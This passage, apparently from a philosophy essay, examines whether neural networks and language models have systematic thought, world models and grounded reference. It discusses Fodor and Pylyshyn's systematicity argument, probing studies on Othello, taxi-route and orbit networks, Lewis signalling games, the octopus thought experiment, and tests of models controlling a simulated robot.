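This is in tension with Smolensky's coffee example, in which the pattern for coffee varied with its container. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and a family resemblance between three meanings wouldn't be enough. Smolensky can meet this objection if his grids use the same pattern for "slower than" in every sentence. But as he relies more on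 fixed patterns, he can claim less of the flexibility that made connectionism attractive.

The grids also grow quickly. If every pattern has 100 numbers, tying a person to a role takes 10,000 numbers, and tying the result to a further role, as in "Anna thinks that John loves Mary", takes a million. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this by multiplying two lists place by place, which gives a list of the same length. Multiplying John by Mary gives the same list in either order, so the network first shuffles one of them in a fixed way to mark which comes second. Supporters say that these networks achieve systematicity and productivity without merely implementing a language of thought, because they use no grammatical rules and their patterns keep traces of the contexts in which people used a word.

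The practical advantage is real, but the claim about implementation is harder to accept. The designer still chooses roles such as "agent" in advance, and the main operations amount to putting an item in a slot and taking it out. Vector methods seem to refute the third step of the argument, since a representation can have recoverable parts that are not physically separate. But using them still means accepting much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because they work by giving representations a structure of roles and fillers, even if that structure doesn't have to look like a sentence.

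### Would symbols guarantee it?

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that connectionism doesn't explain why people are always systematic, because it allows for networks that aren't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that researchers can train a network to be systematic, but pointed out that researchers could also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

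The language of thought also allows both systematic and unsystematic thought. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Kenneth Aizawa's argument for this, which uses the example of a machine with separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Someone could easily program it to write "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". The symbols make systematic thought possible, but the machine also needs a suitable program to produce it. David Chalmers added that if Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument worked against every network, it would also work against the brain, which is a network of nerve cells.

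Given these replies, both sides can describe a mechanism that would make people systematic, and both must explain how people come to have it. Fodor's explanation is probably evolution, while connectionists usually appeal to learning, so it is important to find out what networks learn.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Hadley argued for testing whether a network can process "Mary loves John" when "Mary" has never been the subject of any sentence in its training, because success after learning many similar sentences isn't enough. An even better test would check whether the network gets the meaning right as well as the grammar.

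Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2018 paper *Generalization without Systematicity* introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands like "jump twice" into a series of actions. The networks did well on new commands that were much like those they were trained on, but mostly failed to combine a newly learned verb with words they already knew.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a follow-up study by Lake, Baroni and João Loula. In the study's command language, "jump around left" means jumping to the left four times. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which had never appeared in their training. But they did very badly on commands that were longer, or even shorter, than those in training. People who understand each part of a command don't usually have this problem unless they forget how the command began.

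In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that they had achieved what they called human-like systematic generalisation by changing how they trained a network. The network practised on a long series of tiny artificial languages that gave the same words different meanings. Remembering a word's earlier meaning did not help, so the network had to work out meanings from a few examples and combine them. This is good evidence that training can supply what Fodor and Pylyshyn expected only from the architecture, although the researchers had designed every exercise to reward combining words.

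Today's language models learn mainly from ordinary text, and they can easily say who loves whom in either sentence about John and Mary. Researchers disagree about whether this answers the challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, though models have improved considerably since it appeared. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) accepts that there are "excellent reasons" to criticise Fodor and Pylyshyn's wider conclusion about connectionism, but maintains that systematicity still needs explaining.

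That more modest position is easier to defend, because a model can give the right answers without anyone knowing why. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's compositionality concerned representations. A model that is right about John and Mary every time might use something like Smolensky's roles, or it might use a mix of separate methods that together handle every case anyone has tested. A model that loses track of a very long sentence may also lack the right structure, or may have it and run into a limit, as people do in the example of the girl, the boy and the man.

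### What a use theorist can answer

A follower of Wittgenstein could start with a child who says "John loves Mary" on suitable occasions but can make nothing of "Mary loves John". We would probably conclude that she doesn't understand the first sentence either, and has learned it whole, as if from a phrase book, like Wittgenstein's foreigner who thinks "Bring me a slab!" is one word. If so, people who understand one sentence understand the other partly because our standard for understanding requires it, and we don't need a theory of the brain to explain that part.

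We do need to explain why nearly every child comes to meet the standard. The use theorist can point to the practice that children grow up in. English speakers put names before and after "loves" without restriction, expect a child to do the same, and correct her if she gets it wrong. The system could therefore belong to the language she learns, without her brain containing a copy of it. Similarly, shopkeepers who use the same currency can all give change for any combination of price and banknote, even if one subtracts and another counts up from the price.

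Language models give this answer some support, since they acquire much of the same ability from a written record of the practice. But the record isn't enough on its own. Any learner, whether a child or a network, must distinguish one person loving another from the reverse, so something inside the learner must differ between the two cases. The use theorist can accept this as a causal claim without accepting that the difference takes the form of a sentence or that it gives the words their meaning.

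Animals are harder for the use theorist to explain. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that any animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and that there may be exceptions, such as an animal that reacts to the whole shape of a predator. But if they are generally right, some systematicity exists without any training in a language, so linguistic practice can't be its only source. The use theorist could reply that comparing shapes is a perceptual skill that an animal can have without inner sentences. She would still have to accept that children have some of this ability before they start to learn words.

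## Do networks trained on text build models of the world?

A network trained only on text learns entirely from how people have used words. If it develops an inner structure that matches some part of the world, and uses that structure to choose its next word, then learning how words are used can produce what researchers call a world model. Researchers can look for one directly because they can record and change the activity of every unit in an artificial network, which nobody can do with Anna's brain.

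### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that follows a board game keeps track of whether a certain square is occupied. They record the activity of its hidden units in thousands of positions, label each record "occupied" or "empty", and train the probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. With two units and weights of 1 and −1, activities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.7, while activities of 0.3 and 0.8 give −0.5. The probe could then classify anything above 0 as "occupied". The researchers test the probe on positions they left out of its training.

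A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. A detective might work out Anna's route home from the mud on her shoes, but Anna didn't use the mud to find her way. A flexible probe may also calculate the answer itself from simpler information in the network.

An intervention is a stronger test. The researchers change the two activities from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8, then let the network continue. If it predicts moves that suit a board where the square is empty, it was using the information about that square.

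*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the difference with a story by the computer scientist Kenneth Li. Two friends call out their moves as they play a board game, and a crow outside the window starts calling out legal moves too. Near its perch, the friends find two sorts of seeds laid out like the pieces on their board. A probe does only this much. The friends then rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

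*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds that the structure must not be a trivial result of the data or the task. If the friends had shown the crow a diagram of the board after every move, a copy of it in seeds would be much less surprising.

### A network that learned Othello

The crow stands for a real network. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

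In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", not the rules or the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They then trained another network without games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

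Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about more than 20% of squares. More flexible probes were wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The researchers then changed the network's activity to flip one disc in each of 1,000 positions, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions would have contained 2.68.

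The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes could read the whole board almost perfectly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model, since the researchers may have described the board in terms that the network doesn't use. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

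### Places and dates

Othello moves are a very simple language. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of geography in models trained on ordinary text. They fed the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", to Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. For the years in which historical figures died, they scored 0.84.

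Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. The model might represent only that Lyon is in France, and the probe might have learned where France is from its training examples. To test this, they trained probes on every country but one and tested them on the missing country. The probes did worse, but still much better than chance. They tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself had a map.

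They also found a unit whose activity followed the dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences about a work that ended "was written in 19", and found that changing this unit's activity was enough to change the decade the model predicted. This shows that the model can use information about dates, but the researchers admitted that they had barely begun to find out how it uses information about space and time in general.

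### Taxi rides in Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves very well without a model of anything. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

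Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They gave networks the start and end of each ride and a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, north", and trained them to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from rides that wandered at random. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a probe could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached.

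But if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after each. The network trained on wandering rides passed this test only half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes only a tenth of the time. When the researchers tried to draw the street map that the wandering network's rides implied, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions and flew over other streets. They also forced some of the turns at random, as roadworks might, and counted how many rides were still valid:

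| Training rides | No forced turns | 1% forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Wandering rides | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the true map.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on wandering rides and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity at least nine times out of ten that the taxi was there. They then "teleported" the taxi when it was one turn from its destination, by replacing the pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 tests. It never did so without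 the change, and did so in only 8% of tests when they used the patterns of random intersections.

The network had a good map but made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 numbers, and the patterns overlap. When a ride has lasted more than sixty turns and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the taxi's position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network chooses a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

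This corrects the earlier conclusion for only one kind of network. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections. It gave excellent directions without much of a map, as long as nothing unexpected happened. The comparison is imperfect because the wandering network was larger and trained on far more rides. Still, it suggests that a network can do a familiar task well without a good model but will probably need one to cope with detours.

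### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described such orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had also learned Newton's force law.

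They trained it a little further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, then used another program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. If the network had already learned something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. When the researchers repeated this with a program that received the true masses and positions, they got Newton's law every time.

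Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the trouble to how the network received its data. The earlier researchers had divided each axis of space into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own "word". At the start of training, neighbouring strips were no more related than any other two, and the network never fully learned which were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, and added random noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors.

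What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When they were given only the last two, a linear probe could recover the force almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.999. When they were given a hundred, the *R*² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. The networks given a hundred positions also made better predictions. Since the researchers used only probes, they didn't show that either kind of network relied on the information the probes recovered.

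The networks that could take in a hundred positions seem to have learned Kepler's model rather than Newton's. Kepler's is still a model, and so is Kelvin's tide predictor, even though no part of it calculates the Moon's pull. The question "Does the network have a world model?" is therefore too vague unless we specify which features of the world the model should share.

### Newer evidence on language models

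The best evidence on language models themselves, rather than on networks trained on taxi turns or orbits, is more recent. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models tasks that required reasoning about relations between things. Models with more than about ten billion weights worked out unstated relations, even between things with invented names. The researchers also found where the models stored these relations. Altering the stored relations gave the models "false memories" and changed their behaviour as expected.

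However, the models didn't usually fit everything into one overall layout. They mostly stored relations as separate links between pairs of things and combined the links afterwards. If they treat Anna's kitchen table in the same way, they store "the cup is to the right of the plate" and "the spoon is to the left of the plate" separately, and work out how the spoon and the cup are related only when the task requires it. On Johnson-Laird's theory, Anna's brother builds a single arrangement as he listens. The models' method is like planning a railway journey from a list of which stations are one stop apart, which is always possible but takes more work than using a map.

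Language models can also follow changes in a story. In 2023, Kim and Schuster tested whether models could keep track of objects as people moved them between boxes. Models trained only on text failed completely, even with 175 billion weights. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights can track entities, and that models did better than people on natural stories. The artificial box task may have hidden an ability that the models show in ordinary prose.

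A network may form a model of a situation but be unable to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, taught language models new patterns in a prompt. The models whose internals they could examine often formed a suitable representation but struggled to use it in simple tasks, and even the best reasoning models available at the time were unreliable. Seven months later, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reported that a few worked examples lead models to use such representations. Some of the earlier failures therefore seem to have occurred because the language models didn't apply representations they had already formed.

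These results are strong evidence that language models contain more than statistics about which words go together. The networks form models of parts of the world, but these are often piecemeal, and the networks use them for some tasks and not others.

### What kind of model is it?

By the standards of the *Tractatus*, the taxi network does quite well as a picture. It has a pattern for each intersection, and the connections between patterns largely match the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues put in the pattern for one intersection and then gave the network a direction to turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. The network can also represent the taxi as being somewhere it isn't.

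The elements of a picture must also be able to combine in ways that the things themselves never have. The Othello network meets this condition even for boards that no legal game could produce. When Li and colleagues changed its activity to represent such boards, its predictions fitted them just as well, with an average of 0.06 errors.

However, these models lack the independent elementary propositions of the *Tractatus*. An Othello square is the player's, the opponent's or empty, and each excludes the other two, just as red excludes green. The patterns for different intersections also overlap, so the network can be partly in the state for one and partly in the state for another, whereas a name in the *Tractatus* stands for exactly one object.

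The taxi network's pattern for the taxi's position also meets Shea's condition that a system must use the correspondence, because changing the pattern changes the turn. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from the network's patterns, with an *R*² of 0.988, but they didn't show that the network uses this layout. By Shea's standard, we therefore have good reason to say the network represents where the taxi is, but not yet that it represents latitude.

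Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the same standard to language models. He argues that a structural match alone doesn't make a model's states represent real things, but that it could if it plays the right role in how the model performs its task. He considers this a real possibility. The taxi network's map would fit an imaginary city with the same streets as Manhattan equally well, so something more, perhaps contact with the world, may be needed to determine which city it represents.

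### The prediction of 1988

Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected successful networks to discredit the idea that a mind must represent the world with a formal theory. They were right that nobody would have to write the theory down. The programmers of the Othello network gave it no rules, and people who build language models don't start by listing facts about water and sand.

But the brothers also suspected that networks would succeed without anything much like a theory inside, and this has held up less well. Several networks have learned structures that match their small worlds, and the taxi network copes with detours better than one with hardly any map. The orbit networks support the brothers better, since the first network predicted the motion of planets very accurately without anything like Newton's law.

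How the taxi network learned its map also fits their picture of a child who learns how to respond before she has any theory. Early in training, a smaller network of the same kind learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. Even in the fully trained networks, intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so many mistakes are harmless because a network that confuses two intersections often still picks a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where a network trained to report the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. These networks do mirror their worlds, but in a way shaped by what they can do in each situation.

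### Signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that structures like these amount to kinds of understanding. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, an idea they trace partly to Wittgenstein, and they distinguish three kinds. In *conceptual* understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they greatly strengthened the pattern, Claude claimed to be the bridge. In *state-of-the-world* understanding, a model connects things with facts about them and tracks changes, as the Othello network does. In *principled* understanding, a model finds a rule that connects many facts.

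Their main example of the last kind is a small network that learned to add numbers as we add hours on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. There, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn and 13 more. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it became almost perfect on new sums. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. If 113 is a full turn, 55 is about 175° and 71 is about 226°. Together they make 401°, which points in the same direction as 41°, the angle for 13.

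This is very different from Block's table of conversations, but Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of them very crude. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined one mechanism that estimated the answer at about 92 with others that worked out its final digits. The Othello network seems to rely less on its internal model of the board near the end of a game, when simpler shortcuts are enough. Sometimes a crude mechanism overrides a better one, so a model that can recognise a valid argument may still reject one because its premises sound absurd. We therefore can't tell from a right answer whether the model understood, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, or took a shortcut.

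A use theorist can accept all these findings and say they explain an ability. Suppose two language models use "left" and "right" equally well in every conversation, but one builds a single layout while the other stores separate links. It seems natural to say that the words mean the same in both and that the models differ only in how they keep track of what people tell them.

A defender of inner models could reasonably reply that the two structures have something important in common, since both preserve the same relations between the same things. But the defender has then chosen which features matter by looking at how speakers use "left" and "right".

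The Othello network raises the same difficulty. If researchers had trained it on games with a different rule for trapping discs, it might have learned an equally accurate representation of the board for that game. This inner board explains how the network finds legal moves, but players decide whether a move is legal by the rules.

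## Is the use of words enough to connect them with the world?

Nothing in the taxi network's map makes it a map of Manhattan rather than of an imaginary city. In the *Tractatus*, names prevent this sort of ambiguity. The lawyer's doll stands for one particular baker, so her model is about him rather than some other man who once stood in front of a car. The later Wittgenstein denied that words in general work by standing for things, so a use theorist has to explain how "cat" comes to be connected with cats. An explanation in terms of use works well, at least in very simple cases.

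### Red for rain

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis described signalling games. Suppose Anna's brother is at the window and Anna is in the hall, where she can't see out. He holds up a red card or a blue card, and she takes an umbrella or a sun hat. Both are pleased if her choice suits the weather. Neither card means anything to begin with.

Her brother has four strategies: red for rain and blue for sun, the reverse, always red, or always blue. Anna also has four, which makes sixteen pairs of strategies. If rain and sun are equally likely, two of these pairs always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two pairs that always succeed signalling systems. In either one, neither Anna nor her brother can do better by changing strategy alone.

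Lewis thought people could reach a signalling system by agreement, by precedent, or because one option stood out. All three require people to already have expectations about each other. Brian Skyrms and others later showed that reward can produce a signalling system without these expectations.

Suppose her brother has one bowl for rainy days and one for sunny days, each with a red and a blue marble in it. He draws a marble from the bowl for that day's weather, shows Anna the card of that colour and puts the marble back. Anna has a bowl for each colour of card, each with one slip marked "umbrella" and one marked "hat", and draws in the same way. If her choice suits the weather, each of them adds another marble or slip of the kind they drew to the bowl they drew from. Otherwise they add nothing.

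At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that on the first rainy day he draws red and she draws "umbrella", and that on the first sunny day they draw blue and "hat". When it rains, he now has a 2/3 chance of showing red, and she has a 2/3 chance of answering red with an umbrella, so they succeed this way with a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They can also succeed if he draws blue and she then draws "umbrella", which has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Their total chance of success is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9.

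| Successes in each kind of weather | Chance of showing red in rain | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 56% |
| 10 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 100 | 101/102 | 98% |

The table assumes that every success has favoured the same code. In practice some will favour the other one, which slows the players down. But in 2009 Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved that, with two equally likely states, players who learn in this way will almost certainly settle on one of the perfect codes in the end. (With three states, or if it nearly always rains, they can get stuck with a code that only partly works.)

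Red now goes with rain only because of how Anna and her brother have used the cards. If he shows red on a dry day by mistake, she takes the umbrella and they both lose, so it makes some sense to call the signal wrong. Millikan's account of the beaver's tail slap is much the same. The game shows that a sign can become connected with the weather although neither player started with a meaning to give it. But it doesn't determine whether the red card means "it's raining" or "take the umbrella", and Kripke's sceptic could ask why it doesn't mean "rain, until next Tuesday".

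Artificial agents can do this with a slightly harder task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave each of two small networks one of three private states, shown to it only at the start. The networks could exchange six meaningless tokens or stay silent, and received a reward when both acted correctly on both states. With messages, they acted correctly on the partner's state 91.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% without them, no better than guessing.

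Wu and Xiao trained ten sender-receiver pairs separately, and no two pairs arrived at the same code. When they matched senders with receivers from other pairs, the tokens gave the receivers almost no help on average, and in 51 of the 90 combinations the messages hurt performance more than they helped. Each pair's history of success and failure determined its code, since the tokens' shapes and the task allowed more than one.

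### A dictionary and an octopus

The connection in these games depends on more than the signals. Anna's brother sees the weather, Anna acts in it, and both of them get wet or stay dry. A stranger who found only a list of the cards he showed (red, red, blue, red) might work out that red is more common and tends to come in runs, but not that the cards had anything to do with rain.

Stevan Harnad raised this problem for computers in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry would lead only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols with the ability to recognise things through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that a language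 model trained only on text is much like Harnad's dictionary learner, because it represents each word by its relations to other words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point with a thought experiment about an octopus in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies very well, although it has never seen the things they talk about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to suggest.

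Bender and Koller drew two conclusions. The first was that a system trained only on the form of language would fail noticeably on new problems. This now looks wrong, since current language models give sensible advice about bears, though they have read far more about bears than two castaways would ever write. The second was that the octopus doesn't mean anything by "coconut". Better answers don't refute this conclusion, because Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

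An example from the linguist Christopher Manning seems to count against it. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns something about the word's meaning from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concluded that language models also learn meanings, since they learn such connections between words. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, replies that the description helps us only because we already understand "oboe" and "Indian". Harnad made the same point with his dictionary example, and it is a good reply to Manning. But it assumes that each speaker must herself have had contact with at least some of the things she talks about, and philosophers had given a reason to question how much she needs.

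### Borrowed reference

Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if he had said "there's an elm in the garden" and the tree was a beech, he would have been wrong. His word "elm" stood for elms because he used it as other people did, and they could tell the difference. Kripke gave the example of the mathematician Peano. Many people have heard only that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic, which Dedekind had stated earlier. When they say "Peano", they are still talking about Peano and have a false belief about him, because they got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano.

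In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to the octopus. The words it overhears have a history as well as a shape, and "coconut" reached the cable from people who had eaten coconuts. If Putnam can refer to elms through his community, perhaps a language model can refer to coconuts in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen didn't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they removed the usual reason for saying that they can't.

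*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from much the same facts but concludes that language models get round the grounding problem rather than solving it, because people have already connected the words in the training text with the world. This is true, but Putnam hadn't solved the problem for "elm" either. The difference is that he had connected other words, such as "tree" and "garden", with things himself, whereas a model trained only on text relies on other people for every word. Harnad's dictionary shows why somebody in the community must have contact with things, but not that every user must.

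But a history isn't enough by itself. A photocopier passes on the word "coconut" without referring to anything. Kripke required each person in the chain to intend to use the name for whatever the previous person used it for. If he had called a pet aardvark "Napoleon", the name would have referred to the aardvark, even though he had learned it from people talking about the emperor. It is hard to say whether a language model has such an intention, but it does much of what would show that Anna had one. If a user says that "Peano" is her dog's name, the model uses the name for the dog. Otherwise it uses the name for the mathematician and accepts correction about his dates. This will not satisfy someone who thinks an intention is more than a pattern of this kind.

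### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role. Many words, such as "unicorn", have a meaning but stand for nothing. On this view, we can't tell whether a model means anything just from knowing that it learned from text. We have to look at how its inner states relate to one another.

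This is a sensible correction to arguments based only on the training method, but it has the same problem with "water" as other conceptual role theories. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that reference is something extra that a word may or may not have. But "the cat is on the mat" is true or false because of a cat, and a theory that leaves out the connection between the word and the cat does not explain why.

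If meaning is conceptual role, a model's words mean roughly what ours do only if its concepts have roughly the same roles as ours. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a flower is. Others were for how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, or through movements of the torso.

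Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model was less like a person than people were like one another:

| Kind of question | Comparisons | Model no less like a person than people are like each other |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six good results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. The two models trained on pictures as well as text also did better on questions about vision. However, these models are now old, and the results of newer tests are more complicated.

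In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Compared with people, the models gave more words merely associated with the noun and fewer emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, no model scored above 0.37 against people, while two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. Larger models did no better. But when they were asked directly how strongly a word relates to qualities such as emotion, colour and touch, the best model scored 0.76, not far below the human level of 0.89. The models seem to have much of the information but not to use it as people do.

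A model can also acquire the missing information without acquiring any senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how they experience various things. Agreement between the model's and people's arrangements of other English words by sensation and movement rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on the English words to 0.577, but training on questions and answers about the senses helped very little.

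Wu and colleagues describe the result as a more "embodied" representation, which is an odd word for a model that had smelled nothing and had received more numbers from people who had. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence of contact with flowers, and a low score doesn't show that "flower" fails to refer to them. Sighted people don't usually conclude that people blind from birth are talking about something else when they use colour words. The ratings do suggest that the concepts of a model trained on text have roles rather like ours in some respects and unlike ours in others, which matters more to Piantadosi and Hill.

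### A robot at the washing machine

Harnad wanted machines to connect their symbols with things through their own senses. Critics of language models could once object that the models, like Searle in his Chinese room, couldn't connect words with anything they saw or did.

This is no longer true of all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models by having them control a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine,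 and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

The rooms were simulated, although Artificial Analysis had tested models with physical robot arms the month before. Even so, a model ordered to add seven to the number on the abacus now finds the abacus, reads the beads, works out the sum and moves the right beads. This sequence includes all three of Sellars's moves. The failures with laundry are only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the word, since a person with stiff hands may be unable to load a washing machine and still know exactly what "laundry" means.

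A model may not even need a robot to connect its words with the world. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, a short paper that also draws on Sellars, suggests that conversations with users can make the connection. Suppose Anna types that it's raining, the model tells her to take an umbrella, and she takes one and stays dry. Anna has done the seeing and acting that the model can't do itself. If she then rates the answer highly and the developers train the model on her rating, the arrangement begins to resemble the game with the cards. The resemblance is only partial because Anna may rate the answer before she goes out, in which case she will reward whatever sounds right.

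Durt thinks none of this would help. He distinguishes the context of a word, which includes people's actions, purposes and shared situations, from its "co-text", which is only the surrounding text. He argues that language models have access only to co-text, and that giving one sensors and motors would merely provide "more co-text", data related to other data. The models work so well because the patterns in what people write are closely connected with the writers' lives.

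The distinction is useful and explains why the two kinds of context are easy to confuse. But the argument about sensors would also imply that Anna has no access to cats, because her brain receives only nerve impulses, which are related to other nerve impulses. Nobody accepts that conclusion. Durt could answer, with Bennett and Hacker, that Anna sees the cat and her brain does not, but then we should also consider the whole robot and not just the language model inside it.

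### Answering for what one says

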